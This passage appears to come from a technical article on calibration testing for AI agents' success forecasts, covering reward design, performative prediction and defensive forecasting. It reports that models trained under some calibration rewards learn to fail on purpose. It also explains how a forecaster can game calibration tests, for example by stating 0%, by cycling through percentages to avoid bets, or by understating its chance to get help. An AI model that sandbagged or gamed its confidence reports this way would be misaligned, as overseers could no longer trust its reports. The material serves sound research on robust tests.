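If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so failing on purpose then gives a higher reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, using a small model and HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63% on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones. With the double penalty,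 accuracy fell to 53% and 10%. It barely changed when the two had equal weights. A logarithmic score, which rewards giving up when p is below about 65%, reduced accuracy to 20% on the easy questions and 2% on the hard ones.

Damani and colleagues had trained a larger model with a logarithmic score on similar questions and saw no collapse, so a flawed reward does not always cause one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, calls the problem a "safe failure" loophole and closes it with a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated probability. The researchers chose the reward in all these experiments, so the results are not evidence that deployed agents fail on purpose.

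### What to read beside calibration

When a forecaster has no influence on the outcome, a proper scoring rule measures much of what calibration leaves out. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

For an agent this isn't enough, because an agent that gives up also has a Brier score of 0. The table compares four calibrated agents on the same 100 tasks.

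| Agent | Success rate | Brier score | Success rate minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0% and does nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Says 100% and solves 30 tasks, says 0% and declines the rest | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Says 60% for every task | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Says 90% for 60 tasks and 15% for the other 40 | 60% | 0.105 | 0.495 |

We can detect the first two agents by their success rate and distinguish the last two by their Brier score. The last column is the average reward under Damani and colleagues' rule. Someone who wants only work that needs no checking might still prefer the second agent to the third.

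The success rate has to cover a fixed list of tasks, with declined tasks and unfinished runs counted as failures. If the agent chooses which tasks go on the list, its success rate depends on both its choice and its ability.

### When the number changes the outcome

A stated probability can also affect the outcome through the people who read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it.

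An agent that states a low probability of success may get human help. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks alone and on 90% with help, and a person helps whenever the stated probability is below 60%. If the agent states 40%, it gets help and succeeds 90% of the time, so a test with a well-chosen bet rejects its forecasts as underconfident after about five tasks. If it states 90%, it works alone and succeeds 40% of the time, so the test rejects its forecasts as overconfident after about four.

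The betting test's null hypothesis is about the chance of success given the stated probability, so the stated probability has to match the chance that results after everyone has reacted to it. If f(p) is the chance of success after the agent states p, then a calibrated statement is a fixed point, a number p with f(p) = p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard for honesty.

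With the sharp cutoff at 60% there is no fixed point, so no single number is calibrated. If people react gradually, there always is one. Suppose the person helps with probability 1 − p. Then

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.5p,

and the fixed point is 60%. An agent that starts at 40% and keeps replacing its number with the latest success rate would move to 70%, 55%, 62.5% and so on towards 60%. Perdomo and colleagues study the same process as repeated retraining. They prove that it converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is well behaved, and that it can otherwise fail.

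Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated public forecasts exist.

There may be several fixed points, and some may be much worse than others. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI can pass a calibration test with any of the three, although the bank would much prefer the first. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, and a forecaster can score well by either.

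Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when an agent's stated probability influences the outcome. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the expected Brier score is 0.9 − 2.3p + 2p², which is lowest when the agent states 57.5%, but the true chance is then 61.25%. Understating its chance gets the agent a little more help, which makes the outcome slightly more predictable. A betting test would need roughly 1,000 tasks to detect this 3.75-point gap. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring statement is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no outcomes, special scoring rules can bring the error as close to zero as desired if the forecaster's influence is bounded.

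A manager deciding where to send help needs the chance of success *without* help instead, which is 40% in the example. The prompt should then ask for that chance, but a helped task doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded alone. The tester can skip helped tasks if the decision to help depends only on information available before the work starts, such as the stated probability. But if tasks with low stated probabilities get help, those probabilities go untested. One solution is to withhold help from a random tenth of the tasks that would normally get it, after the agent has stated its probability and without telling the agent.

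### Passing the test without knowledge

A forecaster who neither influences the outcome nor knows anything about it can also look calibrated. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, so a rejection is as sound as before, but the test is less able to reject such a forecaster.

For any fixed forecasting rule, some sequence of outcomes makes its forecasts badly calibrated. In Dawid's counterexample, the event happens exactly when the stated probability is below 50%, so forecasts below 50% are always too low and all others are too high. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that randomising removes this weakness. A forecaster who draws the probabilities partly at random can bring them as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

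A small example shows why. Suppose the tester uses λ = −1 below 50%, a bet on success, and λ = 1 from 50% upwards, a bet on failure. The forecaster says 49.9% or 50%, each with probability one half, and the outcome cannot depend on the draw. If the event happens, the tester's expected gain is

½ × 0.501 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.0005

of the capital. If it doesn't happen, the expected gain is ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.499, which is again 0.0005. Numbers closer together make it smaller still.

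Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extended the result from calibration to any bounded bet that the tester announces beforehand. If the forecaster knew the true chance and stated it, the tester would expect to gain nothing. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster without that knowledge can do almost as well by drawing the stated probability p from a suitable distribution.

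### Defensive forecasting

If the bet changes continuously with p, the forecaster doesn't even need to randomise. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, proved this for yes-or-no outcomes, and the proof is short. Before each round the tester announces a stake λ(p) for every number the forecaster might state, and λ(p) is a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. The capital will be multiplied by

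1 + λ(p)(p − Y).

There are three cases.

- If λ(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster states that p. There is no bet, and the factor is 1.
- If λ(p) is positive everywhere, the forecaster states 0. The factor is 1 − λ(0)Y, which is at most 1.
- If λ(p) is negative everywhere, the forecaster states 1. The factor is 1 + λ(1)(1 − Y), which is also at most 1.

A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. The capital never grows, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

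In the first case, the forecaster copies the tester by stating a probability p that the tester's own probability q will equal, which makes the stake zero. If the tester sets q halfway between p and the success rate so far, for instance, the forecaster only has to state the success rate so far. A test that checks only for overconfidence falls under the first two cases, and a forecaster can always pass it by stating 0%.

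Vovk and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called K29. It looks for a probability p at which past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors made when the stated probability was close to p. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts nearly matched a running success rate. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes such methods as correcting past mistakes, and Vovk and Shafer suggest calling the results "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

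The tally rule from earlier sets q = p for any value that the model has not stated before, so a model can avoid every bet for 99 tasks by stating each whole percentage from 1 to 99 once.

These results describe what a forecaster could do in theory. To do it, an agent would need to know the tester's rule and the earlier outcomes, and to compute its stated probability from them instead of from the task. An agent that starts each task with an empty context and has no access to the log cannot do that.

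### What defeats such a forecaster

**Secret bets.** The proof fails if the forecaster doesn't know λ(p) before stating p, but the forecaster can defend against many rules at once. If K rules each start with an equal share of the capital, their combined bet is still continuous, so the forecaster can keep the total from growing. No single rule can then multiply its share by more than K. If rejection requires a factor of 20, none of 19 rules can reject, but with 1,000 rules the tester's actual rule might. Secrecy therefore helps most when the tester has many plausible rules to choose from.

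A tester whose bets can jump between nearby probabilities, such as 49% and 50%, can switch from betting on success to betting on failure without passing through zero. Vovk and Shafer show that such a tester can double their capital in every round of Dawid's counterexample. The forecaster can again respond by randomising. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that the result for randomised forecasts follows from the result for continuous bets by smoothing out the jumps.

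Randomising works only if the outcome doesn't depend on the number drawn, and the sharp cutoff for human help makes it depend on that number. The agent could say 59.9% on four tasks in ten and 60% on the rest. It would succeed on 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, which is 60% overall. The agent looks calibrated if both numbers go in one bin, but a tester who separates them can reject calibration after about 21 tasks.

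Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find randomised predictions of this kind efficiently, even when outcomes respond discontinuously to the forecast. The guarantee for the practical algorithm covers tests that are continuous in p. He also shows that performative predictions can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. If people made the chance of an event equal to whatever the forecaster said, constant forecasts of 50% and 100% would both be calibrated, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0 respectively.

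A defensive forecaster that ignores a question's topic can lose to a tester who sees it, just as the earlier model can that always states 95% but does worse on history than on arithmetic. The forecaster can respond by getting the same information and applying the defence to each topic separately. Whether it is fair to demand this of an agent without that information depends on the choice of past record. The tester should not reveal q until the agent has stated p, because an ignorant forecaster could copy q.

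Tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes have a more basic limit. Shmaya proved in 2008 that a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can do as well as one who does on any such test in a very broad mathematical class. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test without this weakness, but it judges a probability model of the whole sequence, which the forecaster must supply at the start. A language model that states one number per task does not supply this.

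If a second model has information about the tasks, the tester can use its stated probability as q and hide it from the first model until that model has answered. A first model that merely describes the past will then lose to a second model with a better logarithmic score.
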